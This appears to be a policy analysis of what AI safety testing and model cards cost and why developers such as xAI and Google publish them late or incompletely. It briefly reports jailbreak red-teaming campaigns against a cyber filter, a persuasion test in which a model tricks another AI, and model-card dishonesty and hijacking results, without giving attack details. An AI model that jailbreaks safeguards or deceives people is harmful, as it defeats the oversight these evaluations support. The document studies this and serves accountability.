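A test's cost depends mostly on whether it needs people. A test that a computer can run usually costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. Tests that need people cost much more, though still little compared with training a leading model. For a company with billions of dollars in sales, the days that testing adds before launch may matter more than the money.

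### Tests that a computer can run

The best public cost figures are for tests of agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks, or roughly $500 per model per benchmark. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity. CyBench's hacking exercises probably cost about the same to run, because they work in much the same way, with software tools and an automatic check of the result.

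Newer figures are in the same range. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of roughly $800 in fees to run one agent through eight benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a longer test. These are the prices outsiders pay to use a model. A developer testing its own model pays only for the computing, which presumably costs less.

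Question sets are cheaper to run because the model answers each question once instead of working through many steps. Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) for the output of Claude Opus 4.1, one of the more expensive models that Kapoor and colleagues tested. At that price, 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $750.

Nearly all the tests in xAI's Grok 4 card are of these two kinds. Even the persuasion test needed no human subjects, because it measured whether Grok 4 could trick another AI model into saying a codeword. The card contains results from eleven automated tests. Running all of them on both versions of the product would have cost about $62,000 at $2,829 per run, the highest price in the next paragraph for a test of everyday agent tasks. The true figure was probably much lower.

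Some automated tests are more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices from 12 cents to $2,829 for one run of an agent benchmark. The highest price is for GAIA, in which a model combines web searches with reasoning. One run of PaperBench, in which a model reproduces 20 research papers from scratch, costs about $9,500. Running every test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

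Running a test several times is worth the money because a single run can mislead. On one customer-service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The same applies to safeguards, which have failed if a model answers a dangerous request even once in eight attempts.

A developer can also save money by stopping the model early in a test, but this makes the result less reliable and can give false reassurance. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that modest limits on computing made models look less capable at hacking than they were.

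These prices can be a serious obstacle for outsiders. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that building accurate tests of hacking skill is becoming "cost-prohibitive" as the tests use more computing. Outside researchers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough, timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. That could exhaust a university group's budget, but $5 million would have been about 0.04% of the revenue OpenAI reportedly expected in 2025.

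### Tests that need people

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), on a model for programmers, is unusually clear about how much time people spent on testing. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards, a filter meant to block help with cyberattacks. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, and found six complete ones. In the other 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases that the filter should have blocked but didn't.

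OpenAI does not give the price of the two campaigns. If the testers cost $240 an hour, or about $500,000 a year for a full-time employee, the campaigns cost about $850,000. Contractors may be much cheaper, and leading specialists more expensive.

More hours don't necessarily make a test better. Britain's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak against the same filter in about 10 hours, though the jailbreak worked only with repeated attempts. OpenAI also noticed that more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and found nothing. A developer with a small budget might learn more from a few very good testers than from a large campaign.

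OpenAI also needed scientists to take its biology tests to measure how well people do on them. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered one set of questions, and twelve experts answered another. For the second set, specialists had written 52 laboratory procedures and three questions about mistakes in each. This work is expensive, but a developer can reuse the questions and the human scores for its next model.

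A human-uplift trial is probably the most expensive common test of biological risk. It measures whether people with access to the model do better at a dangerous task, or one like it, than people without access. Developers have published little about what these trials cost. As a rough illustration, paying 100 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $200,000. A trial in a laboratory would also need equipment, supervisors and safety checks, and could easily cost several times as much.

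Human tests are also harder to speed up than automated ones. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their automated tests from weeks to hours by running them on hundreds of virtual machines at once. More testers can finish a search for jailbreaks sooner, but a laboratory trial still takes at least as long as its experiments.

### What official estimates include

Governments usually estimate the cost of required reporting, which may be much lower than the cost of the tests behind the report. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of advanced models to report to the government (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). According to CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, the bureau expected the reporting to take about 15 companies a total of 5,000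 hours a year. That is about 333 hours per company, or about $80,000 at $240 an hour. CCIA objected that quarterly reporting was too burdensome and asked for a yearly or half-yearly schedule.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what developers of large models would have to spend under the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version under negotiation. The nonprofit's estimate covers tests by the company's own staff and by outsiders, technical documentation and a quality management system. The next table compares these costs with the investment needed to build the model. Training compute is the number of calculations used in training, and the euro totals in the third column are sums of the nonprofit's separate estimates.

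| Training compute | Investment in the model | Estimated cost of compliance | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The investment in the largest model is about 33 times that in the smallest, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much, because much of the work doesn't depend on the size of the model. For example, The Future Society assumed €360,000 for documentation and quality management at every size. On these figures, compliance costs are lowest relative to investment for the companies that build the largest models.

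The estimate may be too low. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that they were affordable. It also left out the cost of testing that developers already did. On the other hand, it used San Francisco salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be 0.7% of the investment in the largest model.

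Other official figures are less useful here. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated costs of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" AI system, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The EU uses that term for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, and has different rules for general-purpose models. Its code of practice for those models says only that assessing and reducing severe risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The fiscal estimates in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, a bill on AI transparency, cover the state's own spending, such as the cost of enforcing whistleblower protections.

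For the largest developers, Belfield therefore seems right to expect documentation to cost a small fraction of what training costs. Mamirov and colleagues are also right that full documentation needs dedicated staff, but a team of five, which is a large commitment for a start-up, is a very small one for Google.

### Adding the cost of delay

We can write the total cost of a safety step as follows:

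**Total cost = direct cost + (days of delay × income lost per day) + exposure cost**

Direct cost is what the developer spends on the tests and the report. Delay cost is the days of delay multiplied by the income lost per day. Days of delay are how long the safety work postpones the launch, which may be far less time than the work takes. Income lost per day is the money the developer would have earned that day and never recovers, minus any expenses it saves by waiting. Exposure cost is what the developer expects to lose because of what the report reveals, through lawsuits, regulation, bad press or repairs it must then make.

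In a hypothetical case, ten employees who each cost $500,000 a year spend six weeks on tests and a report. Their time costs about $577,000, and $200,000 of computing brings the direct cost to about $777,000. Most of the work overlaps with product preparation, but it still delays the launch by 14 days. If the company expects the model to bring in $5 billion a year, it forgoes about $192 million of revenue during the delay, nearly 250 times the direct cost.

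Adding the 3,526 hours of red-teaming from OpenAI's card, at $240 an hour, would roughly double the direct cost to $1.6 million, which is still less than three hours of revenue.

However, the company would lose less than the forgone revenue, because many customers will buy the model two weeks later, and subscribers to the old model will mostly keep paying while they wait. The company also saves the computing it would have used to serve the new customers. Suppose it permanently loses a tenth of the $192 million, and would have spent half of that tenth on computing. The loss is then $9.6 million, about 12 times the direct cost. The delay would cost less than the tests only if this loss were below 0.4% of the forgone revenue.

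The loss could also be larger if customers switch to a rival during those two weeks and stay there. Google released the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro early, which suggests that even two weeks mattered to it. But the March version brought in little direct revenue from free users, so delaying their access would mainly have lost Google attention and future customers. Nobody outside the company can estimate those losses well.

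### What a delay can and cannot explain

The cost of delay is a plausible reason for a developer to skip tests before a launch. In the example above, a manager gains far more for the company by saving two weeks than by saving the entire testing budget. Offering to pay for the tests wouldn't change that manager's mind, but faster tests might, as might a rule that made competitors wait too.

The delay a test causes depends partly on planning. OpenAI's testers worked their 3,526 hours in December 2025 and January 2026, using earlier models connected to the same filter. OpenAI published the system card on 5 February, so most of the human work was over before the new model came out. OpenAI acknowledged that some results could differ with the final model, but thought the differences were unlikely to be significant.

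Companies have less excuse for skipping automated tests. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. Once the benchmarks are set up, a company with enough computers can test each new model in hours. Unless xAI still had to set up the question sets it later reported for Grok 4, it would have needed little time to run them before 9 July 2025.

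Once the tests are finished, a company can release the model and write the report afterwards, without delaying the launch or losing sales. Avoiding a delay therefore cannot explain why a report on finished tests appears weeks after the launch, or never. The only direct cost left is the writing, which would be about $38,000 if two employees at the salary in the example spent two weeks on a seven-page card.

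If the company insists on publishing the report at launch, writing it could delay the release. But the company can write most of the report while the tests are running and add the last scores when they arrive. If the report still isn't ready, it can publish a table of scores on the first day and the explanation a week later. Google's 22 days and xAI's 42 days are both a long time for seven pages.

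A better defense is that the people who understand the tests are busy with the next model. Taking them away for two weeks might delay that model and so reduce the company's income. This could explain a short lag at a company with few qualified staff. It is less convincing for a company that can hire more people, especially since someone who didn't run the tests can do much of the writing. It also gets weaker with every month without a report.

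A company may also have launched first and finished testing later. The sales it would have lost to a delay could then explain why it didn't wait, and some of the reporting lag would be time spent on tests. But after the launch, further tests no longer delay sales of that model, so the launch date doesn't explain why a company never runs them or never publishes the results. The remaining explanations are the direct cost, which is small for these companies, the risks of exposure, and indifference.

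### A race in which safety costs speed

A day's delay hurts a company most when the first to finish takes most of the reward. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

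The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 (whoever causes it), and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind losing to a rival, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an additional risk *ε* of causing a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

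*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If enmity between two teams is 0.5, with *μ* still at 1, both choose complete safety. The teams that take risks don't want a disaster, but a more careful team would be more likely to lose.

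Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. Teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. A safety report describes what a model can do, but it probably adds little to what rivals know about the race, because developers already advertise their best scores.

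Later work changes some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a fixed cost and move more slowly than careless ones, much like the direct cost and delay in the formula above. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second can make companies race however large the shared disaster would be, whereas under the standard theory they should wait when a mistake would cause very large losses.

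The race model gives a good reason why a company might value a day at much more than a day's revenue. It fits the chatbot market only roughly, because no company has won for good. Google and xAI each released a leading model in 2025, and rivals soon released better ones. A company that comes second in July can still lead in September, so a two-week delay is less serious than it would be in a race with a single prize.

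The model also doesn't explain why companies in the same race behave differently. Anthropic and OpenAI faced much the same competition as Google and xAI in 2025 but usually published their reports at launch. Armstrong and colleagues find that when each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams choose more safety because they have speed to spare. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their work, counts money as part of a team's capability. Other things being equal, Google should then be among the more careful companies given its wealth, but in March 2025 it published less than OpenAI and Anthropic usually did at launch.

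Most importantly, the teams in the model choose only how much speed to give up for safety, not whether to publish anything. Publishing the results of finished tests doesn't slow a company down, so it could race as hard as its rivals and still release a safety report.

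## Why would a developer that can afford a safety report not publish one?

In economic theory, a company has a reason to publish its test results even when nobody requires it to, because buyers should be suspicious of a seller that withholds information about its product.

### Why silence should backfire

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, even the maker of a mediocre product should reveal how good it is, a result known as a disclosure theorem. In a simple example, three companies sell products worth $90, $60 and $30 to a buyer. Each company knows its own product's value and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the three values but not which product has which value.

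If all three companies keep quiet, buyers will pay the average value, $60. The company with the $90 product can get more by proving what its product is worth, so it does. The other two products are worth $45 on average, so buyers lower their offer to $45. That is less than the $60 product is worth, so its maker discloses too. Buyers then know that the only company still silent makes the $30 product.

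Most of the theorem's conditions fail for safety results. If they held, a developer with a fairly safe model would publish its results without a law requiring it, so that nobody mistook the model for the most dangerous one on the market. Something similar does happen with capabilities, which developers readily advertise.

The theorem assumes that disclosure is free. Suppose it costs each company $20. The maker of the $90 product still discloses, because the $30 it gains exceeds the cost. The maker of the $60 product would gain only $15, so it keeps quiet, and buyers can no longer tell the two cheaper products apart. At a cost of $35, all three companies keep quiet. A seven-page model card is cheap to write, but the cost of disclosure also includes everything a company expects to lose by publishing it.

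Buyers must also know that the company has something to disclose. Suppose six companies each sell one product. Three have never tested theirs, and those products are worth $60 on average. The other three have tested theirs and found values of $90, $60 and $30. The companies with the $90 and $60 products disclose their results. The four remaining products are worth $52.50 on average, so the company with the $30 product gets $22.50 more than the product is worth, because buyers don't know that the company ran a test. Outsiders were in much the same position in July 2025, when they couldn't tell whether xAI had tested Grok 4.

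The theorem also assumes that disclosure is credible. AI developers run most of their own tests, choose which ones to report, and can change the grading between models, as xAI did with its honesty test. A careful reader will therefore give a good score less weight, so the developer gains less by publishing it.

Finally, buyers have to notice when a maker hasn't disclosed and react to it. Suppose that only one buyer in ten draws the right conclusion, and the other nine still pay $60 for any product without a disclosure. After the best product's maker has disclosed, the maker of the $60 product can still get $58.50 on average without disclosing. Disclosure would gain it only $1.50, so any cost above that will deter it. When Transformer criticized Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reader commented that they had been using the model a lot that week and would have to work out whether they could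 ethically continue. That reader reacted much as the theorem requires, but only after a journalist had pointed out that the card was missing.

Even a well-informed customer may not care about a model's risks to other people. The theorem concerns a product's value to its buyer, whereas a model that knows too much virology is mainly a danger to others. That model may be the better product for a subscriber who wants help with a biology degree. Business customers have more reason to ask about faults that would affect them.

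A developer therefore probably loses few sales by keeping quiet about dangerous capabilities, so a fairly weak motive may be enough to stop it from publishing a safety report.

### Fear of what a report reveals

A safety report can be used against the company that wrote it. If someone later misuses a model to make a weapon, a victim's lawyer could point to the model's published score on a virology test as proof that the company knew of the danger. Publishing a safety standard also lets anyone check whether the company has met it.

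Critics already use safety reports as evidence against the developers that publish them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher accuses xAI of ignoring its own rules when it released Grok Code Fast 1, citing the 71.9% dishonesty rate in xAI's model card. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, and its case against OpenAI also relies on the company's own words. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for hacking ability, and according to Gallagher, its safety framework then called for safeguards against misalignment. On page 29 of its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

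A published standard can also put pressure on the people who interpret the tests. Under Anthropic's old safety framework, a worrying enough test result could have required the company to slow down. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

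Anthropic usually publishes a good deal, but it later chose to promise less where breaking a promise could have legal consequences. Shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect, it wrote a separate document to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary framework, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Gallagher, who wants stricter rules, reads this as an attempt to minimize commitments, though a lawyer might call it ordinary caution.

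If a company is worried about exposure, we would expect it to publish its good results and leave out the bad ones. Consistent with this, xAI removed the British institute's warning about Grok 4 and the hijacking test on which Grok 4.20 had done badly.

Fear of exposure is a less convincing reason for publishing the whole report late. Both delayed reports did contain unwelcome news: Grok 4's virology score and the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed. But Anthropic published similar news about Claude Opus 4 promptly. xAI also published the 71.9% figure, which it could easily have left out and probably would have if it had mainly been afraid of its own results.

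Keeping a finished report private also gives a company little protection in court. In an American lawsuit, the plaintiff can usually demand relevant internal documents, including unpublished test results. Withholding the report makes such a lawsuit harder to start, but the results may still come out once the case is under way. Skipping the test avoids creating that evidence, so fear of lawsuits is a stronger reason to skip testing than to withhold results.

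### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI has explained in court why it objects to one kind of disclosure. California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face".

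xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a limited disclosure "as a precaution". It set out its arguments at length in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to block enforcement of the law while the case continued.

One argument against publishing is that it would reveal trade secrets. xAI says that a model is only as good as its training data, so rivals who learned what data it used could get the same data. In its example, many developers might collect legal rulings from the courts' websites, but a company that also knows of less obvious sources can train a better model. Rivals would also benefit from knowing how much data a company used and how it cleaned the data. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use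 without paying for it. xAI argues that a trade secret is property whose value lies in its secrecy, so forcing a company to publish it amounts to taking it.

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But he found xAI's description of its secrets too general to distinguish them from what everyone in the field knows, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

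xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish things it would rather not say. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints long extracts from Bernal's ruling of March 2026, in which he treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning roughly speech that informs people about something they might buy. For commercial speech he applied a more lenient test. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and does not go further than necessary.

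The two sides disagree about whether customers have any use for the information. xAI says that consumers care how well a model performs and that only competitors would study the details of its data. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use them. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether the developer had trained the model on medical data. He refused to block the law, but wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on free speech, though not that it was likely to win.

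xAI's remaining argument is that the law is too vague to obey. California did not define "dataset" or "data point", or explain how detailed a high-level summary must be. Bernal thought the list of twelve topics gave developers enough guidance. He also noticed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California answered in July that the required facts are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute at Columbia University and a number of other groups filed briefs in support of the law. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s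 AI Disclosure Law*, writes that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. As of that hearing, xAI had not obtained an injunction, so the law remained in force.

The case is about training data, but its outcome also matters for safety reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court applied strict scrutiny and ruled for xAI, companies could use the decision to challenge state laws on safety disclosure. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against xAI, said one could plausibly conclude that "xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". Rashkovich is not neutral, but xAI has reportedly also sued over Colorado's AI law. He expects California to win.

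One of the climate rulings may show which disclosures a court would let a state require from AI developers. According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the same appeals court decided on 9 November that California may require companies to report the emissions from their own operations, but it blocked a requirement that they publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court was not considering AI, but if judges treat AI in the same way, a state might find it easier to demand a model's virology score than the developer's opinion of how dangerous the model is.

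The lawsuit does little to explain why the Grok 4 card was late. A company worried about trade secrets could hide how it built a model and still publish the model's scores on standard tests. xAI says it does roughly this. In its motion, it says it "values consumer confidence" and cites the Grok 4 Fast model card as an example of the useful information it publishes. A rival could not use a virology test score to work out where xAI got its data. xAI published Grok 4's scores in August 2025 without disclosing its datasets, and it could have done the same in July.

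Security is a better reason for leaving out certain details than for withholding a whole report. The Hacking Policy Council advised against requiring developers to share the results of adversarial testing with the government, because this could "inadvertently create significant security risks", as Transformer reported. A working jailbreak is an obvious example of a risky detail, but a company can omit its text and still report how often its safeguards failed.

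A principled objection to compelled speech does not explain the delay either, because someone who objects only to compulsion may be willing to publish voluntarily. xAI had already agreed in Seoul, without legal pressure, to report publicly on its models.

### Doubts about the danger, or about the paperwork

Perhaps the people in charge don't believe the risks are real, or don't believe safety reports reduce them. If so, they would publish short reports late, or only when someone insisted, and paying for the reports would not change their minds.

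When Musk testified in April 2026 at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked whether he knew anything about the company's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" His own company had already published several system cards. He doesn't sound like someone who spends much time on them, though he may have been joking or may not have recognized the nickname. It would be unfair to conclude from one remark that he thinks the documents are worthless.

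Musk does seem to believe that AI is dangerous. He has warned about it for many years, and in the same testimony he said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk". When the lawyer asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, he answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Musk appears more doubtful about safety departments. In February 2026, former employees told The Verge that xAI no longer had a working safety team. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" (quoted in MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). Engineers who think about safety while they build a model may prevent more harm than a separate office that writes about it afterwards. However, if everyone shares responsibility for safety, it isn't clear who has to have the model card ready on launch day.

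One former employee said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The claim is anonymous and secondhand, but xAI has expressed a similar, milder view publicly. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) advertises "non-intrusive" safeguards and says that the company does not restrict "any legitimate use case". A company with this view can still test its models carefully, but it is likely to see safety work partly as an obstacle for customers.

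AI Lab Watch, which wants more safety work, found that companies' test results mostly did not support their conclusions. Someone who agreed could reasonably ask why xAI should hurry to publish a similar document. But outsiders can use the figures even if the company's conclusion is weak. Biosecurity experts did not need xAI's opinion of Grok 4 to see that a score of three times the experts' rate was important.

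This explanation fits Grok 4, which xAI released without a card or a stated reason, and the later cards that put coding scores first. It fits Grok 4.20 less well, because xAI added a new sabotage audit to that model's card and published some embarrassing results. It doesn't fit Google, which defines its critical capability levels in detail and has repeatedly said that its testing is rigorous.

### Nobody with the authority to wait

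A safety report will reliably come out on launch day only if somebody has both the job of writing it and the power to hold the release until it is ready. Otherwise, the delay between release and report will vary from model to model, and the reports will contain careless mistakes. Changing who decides when to release would help more than increasing the budget.

A good deal of evidence points to weak organization at xAI, though much of it comes from people who left unhappy. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led both research and safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026. By then six of the twelve founders had left, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). If Ba had the final say on safety, he was responsible both for producing better models and for deciding whether to hold them back. In Futurism's *Safety Last*, a former employee calls safety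 a "dead org at xAI" and says there is "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Futurism, The Decoder and MEXC all relied on The Verge's interviews, so their articles are not independent evidence.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made similar claims under his own name. He worked on post-training, the stage at which a company shapes how a model responds to users, and he sued xAI in California in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to speak to its leaders on the subject. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, according to The American Bazaar, so he has a professional interest in AI risk as well as a dispute with xAI. Unlike anonymous quotations,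 his allegations can be tested in court, though no court has yet ruled on them.

This evidence is hard to apply to Grok 4, which xAI launched two months before it dismissed Kim and seven months before Ba left. The evidence better fits the late card for Grok 4.20, whose beta reportedly opened in February 2026, the month of the departures. But that card was one of the company's fullest, so somebody at xAI must still have been doing safety work.

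The cards look like the work of an overstretched team. The reused conclusions, the error in the language test and the conflicting accounts of the biology tests seem more like mistakes than attempts to deceive, especially since the company itself pointed out the language error.

Disorganization cannot explain every omission, because a disorganized company should leave out good results as often as bad ones. xAI left the hijacking test out of the Grok 4.5 card but reported the coding scores.

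The evidence about Google is thinner. In March 2025 Wired reported that the company had a record of rushing product testing and that "several reviewers quit" because they felt Google had not fully addressed their concerns. Transformer, which summarized the article, added that Google's trust and safety teams had since created new roles. The summary does not link those reviewers to Gemini 2.5 Pro or to tests of dangerous capabilities.

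When Google brought its May 2025 release forward, someone had the authority to change the launch date and apparently did not have to wait for the revised model card. Google later published model cards on launch day, more likely because its procedure changed than because its budget grew.

Weak organization is partly a matter of cost. Hiring another employee or two to write safety reports would cost these companies a negligible amount. Giving someone the power to stop a launch costs nothing until that person uses it, but then the delay would cost the company money. A company that refuses to give anyone this power may be unwilling to risk the delay.

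### Reading the promise narrowly

A company can also say that its promise doesn't cover a particular model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI similarly played down the dishonesty of Grok Code Fast 1, arguing that the model was meant for coding.

Google had another such dispute over an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which it released on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An increase of 53.5 percentage points seems to qualify. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think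 ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.

The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. If so, the cost of testing cannot explain why Google didn't publish the results with the model. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher guesses from the timing and test scores that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. That would have given Google a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a full safety report would have revealed the new model a week early.

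Some narrow readings of a promise to report on new models are reasonable, because every such promise needs a limit. A developer doesn't need to run a new virology test each time it fixes a spelling mistake in its app. The problem is that the company sets the limit after it has built the model and knows when it wants to launch.

A company can also use a label to justify not publishing a report, but the label doesn't explain why it didn't want to publish one. Google was free to publish a card for an experimental model, and about three weeks later it did. It must have had some other reason to use the label, even if only that the card wasn't finished. The label doesn't explain Grok 4's missing report either, because xAI presented that model as the smartest AI in the world and did not claim that it was too small or too preliminary to need one.

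### Comparing the explanations

Companies' motives are private, so any ranking of explanations is partly guesswork. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most likely explanation is that Google set a launch date without making sure the model card would be ready, and that the "experimental" label made launching without it easier to defend. For Grok 4, xAI's leaders probably did not consider a safety report important enough to have one ready, and a stretched team may have made the problem worse. Fear of exposure remains a serious possibility in both cases, though it better explains why xAI left out particular results than why either company published a whole report late.

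Exposure and trade secrecy are indirect costs, because a company that withholds a report for either reason expects publication to lose it money. An offer to pay for the tests and the writing would not remove these costs. Doubt about the value of safety reports is not a cost. In the table, "Grok 4.5" refers to the results and thresholds missing from that model's card, and "Deep Think" refers to the February 2026 update.

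| Explanation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Grok 4.5 | Deep Think | Is it a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of exposure | possible, since the model had passed a hacking alert threshold | possible, given the virology score | good fit | no direct evidence | yes, exposure cost |
| Trade secrecy | poor fit | poor fit | poor fit | possible, if it ran on an unannounced model | yes, loss of a competitive advantage |
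| Objection to compelled speech | no evidence | poor fit, since xAI had volunteered to report | no evidence | no evidence | no |
| Doubt about the risks or the reports | poor fit | good fit for doubt about reports | good fit for doubt about reports | poor fit | no |
| Weak organization | good fit | plausible, but most of the evidence is later | partial fit, since the coding results are complete | not known | partly, through delay |
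| Narrow reading of a promise | good fit, but needs another motive | does not apply | does not apply | good fit, but needs another motive | no |

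## Did laws and public criticism change what developers publish?

Outsiders can usually see how a company responds to a new law, even when they cannot see its motives. A law that requires safety reports leaves the direct cost of producing them about the same, since the developer pays for the same tests and writing. However, the government can now fine a developer that publishes nothing. If the developer then starts to publish, it could evidently have afforded to do so before.

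The test can't rule out direct cost as the reason a developer hadn't published, because compliance shows that the developer was able to pay for a report, not that it was willing to. Suppose a company has finished its tests, needs $38,000 to write them up (the earlier estimate for a seven-page card), and expects to gain nothing from doing so, so it doesn't publish. A possible fine of $1 million would change its mind if it thought the chance of paying was above 3.8%. But so would a grant of slightly more than $38,000, which means the direct cost was what had stopped it. For a company with billions in revenue, though, $38,000 is unlikely to have decided the matter.

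A fine is less effective at offsetting the cost of delay. In the earlier example, a company lost $9.6 million by postponing a launch for two weeks. If it cared only about money, it would launch on time and pay the $1 million fine.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later adjustments, so an adapted version of a very large model is also covered. A smaller model trained from scratch may not be covered, even if it behaves badly.

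The developer of a covered model must publish a "transparency report" on its website before or when it deploys the model. The basic version only has to give the release date, the model's supported languages and intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company, so it can leave out test results.

Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. A system card that contains all this counts as a transparency report.

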